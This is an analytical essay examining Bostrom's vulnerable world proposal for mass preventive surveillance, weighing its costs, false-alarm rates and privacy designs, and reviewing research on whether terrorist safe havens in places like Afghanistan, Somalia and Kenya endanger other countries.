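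The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to an officer at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Police arrest or otherwise penalize the few people who persist after repeated warnings.

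People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other people and software monitor the officers for abuse.

Bostrom also mentions a partial version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. This would be cheaper and would leave most people alone, but it could catch only plotters who were on the list. If the list named 80 million people and included half of all plotters, the other half would go untagged.

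### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. When he published this in 2019, it was true at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, but not at market exchange rates. Monitoring the world's 7.7 billion people would have cost about $1.08 trillion, which was about 0.8 per cent of world GDP at purchasing-power parity (roughly $135 trillion) and 1.2 per cent at market rates (roughly $88 trillion). Economic growth has since lowered the share to a little over half a per cent at purchasing-power parity and about 1 per cent at market rates.

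Market exchange rates are probably the better measure for cameras, chips and computing, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing-power parity suits the wages of local staff. The world could afford the system on either measure, but a uniform price would be a far greater burden for poor countries. In a country with an average income of $1,000 a year, $140 is 14 per cent of that income, so rich countries would have to pay for much of the system or accept gaps in coverage.

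The $140 is also a supposition rather than an estimate. It comes to 1.6 cents an hour, which has to cover the tag, data transmission, storage, software and staff. The staff costs depend on how often the software needs human help. If an officer spent five minutes a month on each of 8 billion people, the system would need about 4 million full-time officers. At $20,000 each, they would cost $80 billion a year, or $10 per person watched. If each person took five minutes a day instead, the system would need over 120 million officers, and their pay alone would be about twice the whole budget.

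Bostrom thinks a working system would plausibly save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That may be right, but it assumes the software is accurate enough to leave officers with little to do.

### What police would have to notice

According to Bostrom, whether police could intercept an attack depends on how long the preparations take, how observable they are, and whether police can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. These factors differ greatly between attacks involving a bomb, a laboratory or a computer.

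Preventive policing is fairly well suited to stopping large conventional bombs, because their makers usually need days or weeks and bulky materials. Farmers also buy and store fertilizer, but they have no reason to assemble a detonator. The bombs in the easy nukes scenario are harder to stop because the police have so little time. Suppose someone needs ten minutes to arrange the glass, metal and battery. If the software raises an alarm after two minutes and an officer spends three more reviewing the feed, the police have five minutes to arrive. Even perfect detection would not stop the bomb in places they could not reach that fast.

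Laboratory work is slow enough to give police plenty of time. The team that reconstructed horsepox took around six months, and cameras could have recorded every step. But the footage would mostly have shown people moving small amounts of clear liquid between tubes, as they would in any vaccine laboratory. It would not have shown which organism was in the tubes, and even identifying the organism would not have revealed a crime, because the research was legal. Police would need to know what people had ordered, which organisms they were growing and why, so checking DNA orders might be more useful than filming laboratories.

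Bostrom argues that the Panopticon would also give authorities control over computers. They would not have to break encryption, because they could see what every user typed and what appeared on every screen. This would work against a person who hacks by hand, but an AI agent can do the work on a distant machine after its user has typed a few sentences, and the user need not watch. In the British government's tests, an agent took a median of about 15 hours to take over a simulated company network, and its user could have slept for part of that time. The typed instructions might not reveal a crime either, because security researchers give agents much the same instructions for lawful reasons. Monitoring the computers that run the models would be more useful against such attacks than filming the people who use them.

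Bostrom finds it plausible that a state could stop a "considerable chunk" of individual-level threats by making full use of today's technology. This is believable when preparations are slow, visible and distinctive. But easier attacks tend to involve fewer purchases, helpers and hours of work, which are the signs police look for. The change that enables individuals to cause mass destruction could therefore also make their preparations harder to detect.

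### False alarms

If one in a million people were plotting an attack, in line with Bostrom's guess, the world's 8 billion people would include 8,000 plotters. A detector that caught 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of innocent people would catch 7,920 of the plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for each plotter it caught.

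Making the detector more specific improves this ratio in proportion.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number flagged | Innocent people per plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 10 |

Bostrom expects that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack, which implies at most about 99 innocent people per plotter. The detector in the example would flag about 1,000 innocent people per plotter, ten times as many as either standard allows. If there were only 800 plotters instead of 8,000, it would flag a hundred times as many as either allows.

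A false alarm need not lead to prison, though. If an officer could clear each person with a five-minute conversation, about 330 full-time officers could clear all 8 million in a year. If each person took an investigator a week to clear, 160,000 investigators could do it in a year, which is still feasible worldwide. The false-alarm problem is therefore a very strong objection to punishing people because a detector has flagged them, but a much weaker objection to questioning them.

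But these figures are for a detector that assesses each person once a year. The Panopticon would monitor people continuously, and an error rate of 0.1 per cent per day would produce 8 million false alarms every day. Almost a third of innocent people would set off at least one in a year. If each investigation took a week, they would require about 58 million investigators. To produce no more false alarms than the yearly system, a continuous one would need a daily error rate hundreds of times lower than 0.1 per cent.

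A second check could help. In a note, Bostrom suggests sending anonymized footage of suspicious activity to 100 random citizens and forwarding it to the authorities if at least 10 of them think it warrants investigation. If each citizen independently had a 5 per cent chance of suspecting an innocent person and a 20 per cent chance of recognizing a plotter, the authorities would receive footage of about 2.8 per cent of the innocent people and 99.8 per cent of the plotters. Applied to the yearly detector, this check would leave about 226,000 innocent people, or 29 per plotter. Fairly poor judges could do this well together because their mistakes would mostly cancel out. But they would all be watching the same footage, so a vaccine researcher who looked like a terrorist to one of them would probably look like one to many.

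Reviewing the people the detector flags cannot find the 80 plotters it misses. Missing that many would be a complete failure if a single successful plot could devastate civilization. To miss fewer than one in 10,000, the detector would probably have to flag people on much weaker evidence, and so would flag many more innocent people.

### What real programmes have achieved

In one of the best-documented tests of bulk surveillance, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected nearly all the calling records of certain American telephone companies. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent agency within the US government, reviewed the programme with access to classified briefings and documents.

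NSA analysts began with a phone number that they had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. They then looked up every number in contact with it, and every number in contact with those, for up to three steps. If each number had been in touch with 100 others and none of the contacts overlapped, three steps would have taken in about a million numbers. From 2012, a court allowed the NSA to automate the process. According to *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the Board chairman's testimony to Congress, the NSA's database then gathered all the calls within three steps of every approved number into one store.

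The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the programme had "minimal value" in protecting the country from terrorism. It could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation, and it knew of no case in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The programme was more useful for finding contacts of known suspects, though this largely duplicated the FBI's own work, and for showing that foreign plots had no American connection. The Board recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members disagreed with parts of its analysis.

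This is strong evidence that collecting a great deal of information can add little to ordinary investigation. It is weaker evidence about the Panopticon, which would watch what people do rather than record whom they call. A lone attacker might never call another suspect but would still have to build a weapon. There may also have been few undiscovered plots for the NSA to find.

Investigators can also fail to use information they already have. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, examined the months before September 11. The CIA knew that two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had links to al-Qaeda. It learned in March 2000 that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles but did not tell the FBI. He used his real name, registered a car and appeared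 in the San Diego telephone directory. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in late August 2001, it gave the job to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case.

Jonas and Harper conclude that the government needed to pursue these leads, and that the hijackers' shared addresses, telephone numbers and credit cards could then have exposed more of the group. They call this subject-based analysis, because it starts with a known suspect. In pattern-based analysis, or predictive data mining, software searches everybody's records for statistical signs of a plot. They think data mining works for advertising but not for finding terrorists. A retailer has many past customers to learn from, can profit from a small improvement in the response rate, and does little harm by posting a catalogue to the wrong person. Terrorist attacks are rare and varied, and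 a mistake may put an innocent person under investigation.

Harper repeated the warning about false alarms when he testified to a Senate committee in 2007. Another witness, Taipale (2007), replied that counterterrorism needs predictive tools and that safeguards such as tamper-proof audit records could protect privacy. Harper also told the senators that secrecy made it hard to tell which government programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked. The later review of telephone records is valuable partly because the reviewers had access to much of the information kept from the public.

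Jonas and Harper make a good case that following known leads was the better way to stop the September 11 hijackers. But a member of the apocalyptic residual with no accomplices or record may not provide a lead until the preparations begin, so the vulnerable world argument depends on the kind of detection they consider least promising. Their study and the Board's review predate software that could interpret video and speech cheaply on a large scale. Such software makes it possible to watch far more people, but it still has very few real plots to learn from, and its designers would struggle to measure how many it missed.

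### Building it before anyone needs it

The main reason to build such a system early and keep it on standby is that a sudden black ball might leave no time to build one. Political support is another obstacle. Bostrom expects the public would demand action after several cities had been destroyed, but he thinks the will to act might never appear if the danger were less obvious.

Cameras, networks and drones are useful against many threats, so a government could install them early. Teaching the software what to look for in advance is harder, because nobody knows what the threat will be. If a blogger published a new way to cause mass destruction, the operators would have a few hours to describe the warning signs, and they would not have tested how many plotters the software would miss. Modern AI models can follow a description in words, which makes this more feasible than it was in 2019. But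 the description would have to distinguish the new method from lawful activity, and a government that had left the system switched off would know little about how often lawful activity causes false alarms.

A standby system could also become an instrument of tyranny. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the authorities switch on only with a warrant. The government might respect the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would still be there if worse people took power. Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. This is a reasonable hope if the early project has safeguards that a later government can't easily remove, but without them that government would inherit a finished system.

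Even a small increase in the risk of tyranny could outweigh the benefit of a standby system. Suppose that a sudden black ball has a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing each year, and that the system would prevent nine in ten of the resulting disasters. It would then reduce the yearly risk of disaster by 0.09 percentage points. If it increased the yearly risk of an equally bad tyranny by more than that, the world would be better off without it. Nobody can estimate either risk precisely enough to make the comparison with confidence.

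The timing argument is also weaker when a danger arrives gradually. Open-weight AI models have trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by roughly four to seven months. That lag is too short to build a Panopticon but long enough to repair software or restrict access to some services. The case for a standby system therefore depends on sudden threats that narrower measures could not handle in time.

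### Less intrusive designs

A bomb-sniffing dog can show that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use this example to introduce systems that enforce rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they can do with it. They divide the task into five parts:

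- **Input privacy** lets someone process information without seeing it.
- **Output privacy** prevents the recipient of a result from working out the private information behind it.
- **Input verification** shows that the information came from a trusted source.
- **Output verification** shows that the processing was done correctly.
- **Flow governance** guarantees that the information will be used only as intended, and settles who can change the rules.

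With input privacy, surveillance software could analyse encrypted footage and reveal only whether it had found a weapon. Trask and colleagues describe several methods that can in theory perform any calculation on hidden data. One of them, homomorphic encryption, needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. If processing made up half of the $140 and encryption made it ten times as expensive, the cost would rise to $770 a person, or more than 5 per cent of world GDP at market rates. Analysing the footage on the tag and uploading only what looked suspicious would be cheaper, but a plotter might then tamper with the tag.

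The detector can run on encrypted footage without losing accuracy, since the same calculation can give the same answer. Encryption doesn't make it more accurate, so it would still miss 80 plotters and flag 8 million innocent people. But nobody would see the footage of the other 7.99 billion people, which is a large improvement in privacy.

Some privacy techniques would defeat the purpose of preventive surveillance. Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that the result hardly depends on whether any one person's data is included. It suits tracking the spread of a disease through a population, but it can't identify a lone plotter, because the noise hides the difference that one person makes.

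Privacy is hardest to protect after an alarm. If the alarm shows an officer only the word "weapon", the officer can't tell a terrorist from an actor with a prop, and has to watch more of the footage to find out. Trask and colleagues use the term "bundling problem" for the fact that people often have to reveal irrelevant information to make the relevant part believable. Once the officer has seen the footage, technology can do little to control what the officer does with it. They call this the copy problem and say it can never truly be solved. Sending the footage to 100 citizens would make the copy problem worse.

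Bostrom suggests that the system might need permission from several independent parties to operate. This makes abuse harder but can also delay an interception. Suppose that five parties must all approve each interception, and that each is late 0.1 per cent of the time. At least one would then be late in about 0.5 per cent of cases, which is about fifty times the failure rate allowed for a system that must stop 99.99 per cent of attempts. Requiring approval from any three of the five would almost eliminate the delays, but then only three would have to collude to abuse the system.

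Somebody must also decide what the software searches for. Plotters can study public criteria and adapt, but if the criteria are secret, citizens have to trust whoever checks that the software is looking for weapons and not for political opponents. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, because every overseer needs another overseer. They think new tools can reduce it, for example by proving that a computer ran only the approved program, but people would still have to approve the program.

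Nielsen proposes a more ambitious goal, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He expects easy improvements because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or effective competition, and have rarely divided the work among parties with different motives. He also observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet companies like Apple seem to have done much less harm.

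The comparison shows that holding a lot of personal information doesn't inevitably lead to terror. But unlike a preventive policing system, Apple cannot arrest anybody and does not have to catch almost every would-be mass murderer. Nielsen acknowledges that the design would require extensive work, and he has not said how such a system would detect an unfamiliar weapon. He cites the messaging app Signal as technology that puts its users first. Signal protects them by making their messages unreadable to the company, so the company could not warn anyone if a user were planning an attack.

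## Terrorist safe havens and ungoverned spaces

Bostrom compares a country that refuses to watch its citizens closely to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. If the comparison is sound, the history of terrorism should offer some evidence for the premise that one holdout country endangers everyone. Since September 2001, governments and scholars have argued about how much terrorists gain from territory where no state can stop them, and several researchers have studied the question with data.

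A safe haven is territory where a violent group can organize, train or build weapons without effective interference. The premise depends on the claims that havens make attacks on other countries much more likely, and that a well-run country would become a haven if it declined to adopt intensive surveillance. Nearly all the research concerns the danger havens pose to other countries, and much less of it covers well-run countries that value privacy.

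### What a group gets from a haven

The 9/11 Commission (2004), which investigated the attacks for the US government, listed what a group appears to need for a complex and catastrophic attack abroad. It needs time and space to plan, leaders who can assemble people, money and materials, and somewhere to recruit, train and vet members. It also needs a way to move people and money, reliable communications and a chance to test the plan. A nuclear, chemical, radiological or biological attack also requires special materials. Local groups need far less to mount bombings like those in Bali and Madrid, which killed hundreds of people.

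Empty land helps with only part of this list, because it is good for camps and firing ranges but has no banks or airports. US intelligence agencies mapped possible havens for the Commission's period by looking for rugged terrain, weak government and few inhabitants, but also for a town close enough to give access to the outside world.

A safe haven also helps leaders control their group's own members. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Al-Qa'ida's (Mis)Adventures in the Horn of Africa*, a 2007 study from the US Military Academy, treats a terrorist group as an organization whose leaders must delegate work to people with different aims. Some members want more violence than the leaders think wise, and others steal. Supervising members closely requires more communication, which gives the police more ways to trace the leaders. Punishing members is also risky. A former bomb-maker from Northern Ireland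 told the researchers that his commander, unlike an admiral, had to worry about being shot by his own men. Jamal al-Fadl stole money from al-Qaeda, ran away when his superiors found out, and offered his help to the US government.

In a haven, leaders can meet, train and discipline their followers with much less risk. This is very useful to an organization with hundreds of members, but not to a person acting alone, who has no followers. The vulnerable world argument is mostly about individuals and small groups, who would gain least from this.

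### Afghanistan and the September 11 attacks

The best evidence that havens matter comes from Afghanistan under the Taliban, who protected al-Qaeda from 1996 to 2001. According to the 9/11 Commission, al-Qaeda used those years to build an organization that could recruit, vet and train people, gather intelligence, move members over long distances and pay for it all. Recruits went to isolated desert camps, where al-Qaeda indoctrinated them and picked the most promising. Veterans who worked together there for years formed close personal ties. The Commission concluded that the United States should identify every actual or potential sanctuary and keep terrorists there "insecure and on the run".

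Stewart Patrick recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Weak Links* that President Bush's 2002 security strategy described failing states as a greater threat to America than conquering ones. In an earlier article, Patrick (2006) noted that people were also blaming badly governed countries for pandemics, crime and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Paul Pillar, deputy chief of the CIA's counterterrorist centre in the late 1990s, disagreed about Afghanistan's importance. His article first appeared in the Washington Post in September 2009 and later in the Bangor Daily News as *The changing reality of havens for terrorist groups* (2010). He argued that the most important preparations for the September 11 attacks took place in German apartments, Spanish hotel rooms and American flight schools, not in Afghan camps. A haven is useful for basic training, but even a very deadly attack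 requires few recruits. He added that terrorists could choose among several unstable countries and that the internet had made them less dependent on any headquarters.

Pillar was writing against the war in Afghanistan. The day before his article appeared, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Mike Mullen, had told Congress that the war was essential to keep the country from becoming a haven again, according to PBS's *Doubts Linger Over Targeting al-Qaida Safe Havens*. RealClearWorld's *Why Al Qaeda Wants a Safe Haven* (2009) also took Mullen's side, arguing that al-Qaeda had weakened greatly since 2001 and needed Afghan territory under Taliban protection to regain the ability to mount a large attack on the United States.

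The two sides agree on more of the facts than they seem to. The Commission itself reported that al-Qaeda took advantage of lax security in Western countries, especially Germany, and that the hijackers found the United States so hospitable that they trained there under their real names. Three of the four pilots had been students in Hamburg before they went to Afghanistan in late 1999, where al-Qaeda's leaders selected them for a plot the leaders already had in mind. Al-Qaeda therefore found people in Afghanistan who could carry out its plan, but the technical skill came from countries with universities and flight schools.

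Pillar also asked whether denying al-Qaeda a haven would reduce the threat by enough to justify a war, which is not the test the vulnerable world argument needs. Even if the reduction were too small to justify a war, the haven could still be intolerable in a world where police must stop 99.99 per cent of attempts, since even a small increase in risk would matter a great deal. But his point about Germany suggests that closing the obvious havens would not have been enough.

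### Al-Qaeda in Somalia

Al-Qaeda's experience in Somalia suggests that a lack of government is not what terrorists want most. Somalia's central government collapsed in 1991. In early 1993, al-Qaeda sent a first group of twelve senior members there, who travelled through Kenya in teams of two or three. They were to find a base close to the Arab world that could replace Afghanistan, and to help fellow militants in Somalia and the Ogaden, a Somali-speaking region of Ethiopia. They set up three training camps with al-Ittihad al-Islami, a Somali Islamist group.

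The Combating Terrorism Center reconstructed what happened to al-Qaeda in Somalia from 27 captured al-Qaeda documents, most of them written between 1992 and 1994. Al-Qaeda had expected low costs and plenty of poor recruits, but one report described how 80 local men had to guard eight Arabs on the way to a camp at Lu'uq. Bandits, bad roads and corrupt officials in neighbouring countries made every delivery expensive, and the safest places to train were so remote that food was a major cost. One senior member proposed buying a boat to carry supplies and earn money from fishing, but he thought al-Qaeda would have to train its own sailor because it could not trust a local one.

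Most Somalis were not interested in joining al-Qaeda. Its members were foreigners who preached a strict form of Islam in a country of mostly moderate Sufis, and a recruit risked losing his clan's protection. At one point, frustrated members listed fighting the clan leaders as their second priority, after expelling Western forces. Abu Hafs, who led the mission, eventually recommended holding the courses in Khartoum, the capital of Sudan, because it would be safer and save on transport. Sudan had a functioning government that was friendly to al-Qaeda at the time.

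The lack of a government also left the camps open to outside attack. Somalia had no government to object when Ethiopian forces crossed the border between August 1996 and January 1997 and crushed al-Ittihad's bases.

Al-Qaeda did much better in neighbouring Kenya, which had roads, banks and a reasonably stable but ineffective government. The group bombed the US embassy in Nairobi in 1998, and in 2002 it attacked a hotel and an Israeli airliner near Mombasa. Kenya's sovereignty prevented foreign armies from pursuing al-Qaeda there, and its own police were too weak to do so. The Center concluded that al-Qaeda and similar groups operate best in weakly governed states rather than failed ones. It also noted that terrorism in Kenya brought the government generous Western aid, which may have given it a reason to tolerate a low level of terrorism.

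These documents are unusually good evidence because al-Qaeda's members were complaining to one another and had no reason to exaggerate their difficulties for an outside audience. But they cover only one organization, made up of foreigners, over about eighteen months. Local militants face fewer of these problems. Al-Shabaab, a Somali group that rose to prominence around the time of the study, went on to control much of southern Somalia, and in 2013 its gunmen killed 67 people at a shopping centre in Nairobi. Geography may also have added to al-Qaeda's difficulties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorism Havens Somalia* notes that Somalia lacks Afghanistan's many natural hiding places.

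### Why a weak state can be better than none

The political scientist Ken Menkhaus reached much the same conclusion in 2003, before the Center published the documents. He observed that terrorists had generally avoided collapsed states and settled in what he called quasi-states, such as Pakistan, Yemen, Kenya and the Philippines. These have governments, but ones too weak or corrupt to enforce the law reliably.

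Menkhaus gives three reasons why terrorists may prefer a quasi-state such as Kenya to a collapsed state such as Somalia. The first is sovereignty. A foreign power that raids a quasi-state may cause a political backlash there and drive recruits to the terrorists, so it usually has to work with the local government, whose officers may leak the plans. The second is that a foreign terrorist can pass unnoticed among the many foreign diplomats, aid workers and tourists in Nairobi, whereas in Somalia everybody knows who the foreigners are and wants to know their business. The third is corruption. Terrorists can bribe a quasi-state's police and border guards, yet there is enough order to protect them from kidnapping and extortion.

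He uses the case of a foreigner suspected of taking part in the 1998 embassy bombings to illustrate the danger of living in a collapsed state. The man lived in Mogadishu for more than four years and owned a hotel with a Somali partner. In March 2003, some combination of local, Kenyan and American forces seized him, although the city had no working police. One rumour was that a rival clan had sold him, and another was that his partner had betrayed him to get the whole hotel. The United States later released him without charge, so he is a doubtful example of a terrorist in hiding, but his case does show that a foreigner can live for years in a city without police and still be vulnerable to the people around him.

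Menkhaus thinks collapsed states are useful to terrorists mainly for transit, because smugglers already working there will move people, money and weapons for a fee without asking questions. He therefore recommends putting more effort into watching beach ports and border crossings than into searching for camps.

Rebuilding a collapsed state to remove a terrorist haven can take a decade or two, and for most of that time the state will be weak but sovereign, which Menkhaus argues is the condition that suits terrorists best. A programme to extend policing to every territory could therefore increase the danger for years before reducing it, unless outsiders provided security in the meantime. Menkhaus suggests that some form of international trusteeship may be unavoidable, though he acknowledges that many people would see it as colonialism.

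### Who governs an "ungoverned" space

In 2003, CIA director George Tenet warned of the world's "vast stretches of ungoverned areas", and politicians from both American parties later used similar language, as a Cato Institute paper records. The political scientists Anne Clunan and Harold Trinkunas criticized this term in their 2010 edited book, *Ungoverned Spaces*. Places that lack effective state control usually have some other authority, such as a clan, a militia, a religious court or a criminal organization. People there still follow rules and pay something like taxes.

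Al-Qaeda's experience in Somalia supports the criticism. Clans and local strongmen decided who could travel, who needed guards and whether strangers were welcome. They stopped al-Qaeda from settling comfortably, even though none of them belonged to a state. Afghanistan is a clearer case, because the Taliban governed most of the country and chose to shelter al-Qaeda. The Combating Terrorism Center argues that al-Qaeda benefited from a sovereign government shielding it from attack.

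Some jihadist leaders saw disorder as an opportunity to take power, but they wanted to replace it with a state of their own. One captured document sets out a plan for Somalia that includes rebuilding state institutions and establishing domestic security. In 2005, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, advised the leader of its Iraqi branch to expel the Americans and then set up an Islamic government.

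If somebody always governs, outsiders can sometimes deny terrorists a haven by dealing with the local power, without installing a new government or creating a world authority. But this depends on the local power noticing the danger. A clan leader will probably hear about a camp with eight Arabs and 80 guards, and is much less likely to hear what one person is doing in a rented room.

"Haven" also covers very different situations. Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, call for distinguishing between kinds of haven. For the vulnerable world argument, it helps to ask whether the government could police its territory and whether it wants to. A failed state can't, and a weak state can do so only in part. An unwilling state could but chooses not to, because it favours the group or objects to the policing.

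| Type of state | What attackers gain | What hinders them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | No police | Bandits, betrayal, poor transport, foreign raids | Somalia in the 1990s |
| Weak | Corruptible police, working banks and roads, some protection from foreign raids | Occasional crackdowns | Kenya around 2000 |
| Unwilling because it favours the group | Open camps and official protection | Dependence on the host, foreign pressure on it | Afghanistan before September 11 |
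| Unwilling because it values privacy | Laboratories, reliable power, universities, little surveillance | Ordinary police, who follow up leads | Germany before September 11, in part |

Bostrom's comparison is with a failed state, but the country he has in mind belongs in the bottom row.

### What the cross-country studies find

Case studies can't show whether havens raise the risk in general, so several researchers have compared many countries over many years. In *Incubators of Terror*, Piazza (2008) used data on 197 countries from 1973 to 2003 to estimate how the number of attacks varied with the severity of state failure. He used a statistical model designed for counts that are usually low but occasionally very high. Countries with chronic state failure were more likely to host groups that carried out transnational attacks, to have citizens who took part in such attacks, and to suffer them.

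Coggins (2015), in *Does State Failure Cause Terrorism?*, examined 153 countries from 1999 to 2008 and found that most failing and failed states were not especially prone to terrorism. The exceptions were countries at war or in political collapse, which both suffered and produced significantly more. Coggins also points out that many indices of state failure used in earlier work include political violence, so a country can count as a failed state partly because it has a lot of terrorism. Some of the correlation between the two would then result from how the index is defined.

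*State Failure and Transnational Terrorism* (George 2018) is the most relevant study for the premise about hold-outs. It covers 1995 to 2013 and separates attacks by where the attackers came from. Failed states had significantly more transnational terrorism by their own citizens at home, but they did not produce terrorists who crossed borders to attack other countries, and they did not attract foreign attackers.

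These results conflict less than they appear to. An attack counts as transnational if it involves people of more than one nationality, so a Somali who kidnaps a French aid worker in Somalia has committed one. Piazza found that failed states produce more transnational attackers, but most of these attackers may have targeted foreigners who were already there. Such attacks are a serious danger to aid workers and diplomats, but they don't support the premise, which is about danger to people in other countries.

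*The Myth of the Failed State and the War on Terror* denies any causal link between failed states and international terrorism. According to ASIS International's *Too Focused on Safe Havens* (2011), Patrick found that a state's weakness does not closely match its usefulness as a haven, and that a weak state with a corrupt government is likely to be more useful to terrorists than a collapsed one. These findings agree with those of Menkhaus and the Combating Terrorism Center in East Africa.

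*Do Failed or Weak States Favor Resident Terrorist Groups' Survival?* (2024) instead examines how long terrorist groups last once they exist. Because these groups can themselves weaken a state, the study tries to isolate the effect of state failure by using natural disasters in ethnically divided countries, on the assumption that disasters weaken governments for reasons unrelated to terrorism. This is not fully convincing, since an earthquake might also help a group directly by giving it desperate recruits. The study finds that groups are more likely to end as the state controls more of its territory, but only up to a certain percentage. Extending control to the last remaining areas may therefore do little against typical terrorist groups.

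All these studies are limited as evidence about catastrophes because they mostly reflect ordinary attacks, of which there are thousands. Suppose a failed state has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of harbouring a successful plot on the scale of September 11 or worse, and becoming a haven doubles this to 0.2 per cent. With 20 such states over ten years, the expected number of plots would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. Most likely there would be none in either case, so researchers could not detect the difference from the data. The studies are fairly good evidence that failed states do not export many terrorists, but they provide very little evidence about whether havens contribute to the rare attacks that matter most here.

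### Afghanistan since 2021, the Sahel and the internet

The Taliban's return to power in Afghanistan in August 2021 led to new evidence for both sides of the dispute. In July 2022, an American drone killed al-Zawahiri, by then al-Qaeda's leader, at a house in central Kabul. The Taliban had evidently not stopped him from living there, so the fear that Afghanistan would shelter al-Qaeda again was well founded. But the strike showed that a friendly government can no longer fully protect a terrorist leader, even in its own capital.

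The deadliest attack abroad linked to Afghanistan since then took place in March 2024, when gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow. The Islamic State claimed the attack, and American officials blamed its Afghan branch, which the Taliban had been fighting for years. A group could evidently help organize mass murder in another country without protection from the government where it was based. The attackers needed little beyond rifles, petrol and a car, none of which had to come from Afghanistan.

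By 2025, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, controlled or contested much of rural Mali and Burkina Faso, considerably more territory than al-Qaeda ever managed to use in Somalia. It had raided neighbouring countries such as Benin but had not attacked Europe or North America. This fits the finding that violence in failed states mostly stays nearby, except that neighbouring countries clearly do suffer. The group may not have wanted to provoke distant powers while it was winning at home, in which case its restraint is weak evidence of what it could do.

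Pillar's prediction that online networks would reduce the need for a headquarters looks broadly right for simple attacks. A person can watch a group's videos and decide to act without ever meeting a member. But the group loses control over the target, the timing and the quality of the work, which makes this a poor way to run a complicated plot like September 11, which required 19 people to do the right things on the same morning. Losing control would matter much less with a weapon that one person could make and use alone.

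### How cheap weapons would change the value of a haven

Groups need less territory when a weapon is easier to make. The five people in Bostrom's "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario need somewhere to work, supplies and enough trust in one another to keep quiet, but not a desert camp, a chain of command or a network for moving hundreds of recruits. Even Aum Shinrikyo, with laboratories and thousands of members, did its weapons work mostly on its own land in Japan. Eliminating every failed state would do little to stop a group like that.

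Testing is an exception. The biosecurity researcher Montague thinks the designers of a new pathogen would have to test it under realistic conditions. If he is right, secluded land with no inspectors might be very valuable to them. But he also thinks this would take a large programme, which would probably need a state's protection. The main concern would then be a sponsoring government, as in Taliban Afghanistan, rather than ungoverned land.

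Cheap weapons would make a functioning country that chooses not to monitor its citizens more useful to attackers. It would have all the advantages that Menkhaus attributes to quasi-states, in a stronger form. Foreign armies would hesitate to raid it, foreign students and biologists would attract no attention, and people could travel to work without guards. It would also have well-equipped laboratories, next-day delivery from suppliers, reliable electricity and colleagues who can explain why an experiment failed, all of which even Kenya lacked in the 1990s. People in such countries learn the skills that Aum could not acquire in secret.

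Attackers might also move to hold-out countries. If one person in a million would attack and 5 per cent of humanity lived in hold-outs, about 400 of the world's 8,000 potential attackers would live outside the system. If one in ten of the other 7,600 moved to a hold-out, that number would rise to 1,160, almost three times as many. The countries they left could stop them only by recognizing them first or by restricting everyone's travel. George found that failed states do not attract foreign attackers. But this finding is not very reassuring here, because far more foreigners want to live in a free and prosperous country than in a failed state.

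An AI agent can carry out a hacking attack from a distant machine, so a country that let anyone rent powerful computers without checks could serve as a haven for attackers who never went there.

Distance also protects the rest of the world less when the weapon spreads by itself. Al-Qaeda had to get its members into the United States, where border officials had several chances to stop them. A contagious disease released in a hold-out country would reach other countries through travellers who did not know they were carrying it. An attacker with easy nukes, by contrast, would probably bomb a nearby city. The hold-out would then suffer much of the harm from its own policy, and its voters would have a strong reason to change it after the first explosion. After the release of a contagious agent, a change of policy might come too late.

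A state that refuses to install a Panopticon can still police its territory. Taliban Afghanistan protected al-Qaeda, whereas a democracy that rejects constant surveillance would still arrest a person whom a neighbour reported for making a bomb. It could also license laboratories, check DNA orders and share intelligence with its allies. Whether it endangered everyone would depend on how many attackers these measures missed, and on whether constant surveillance elsewhere caught such attackers. If surveillance missed nearly as many plots as ordinary investigation did, the democracy's refusal would add little to the world's risk.

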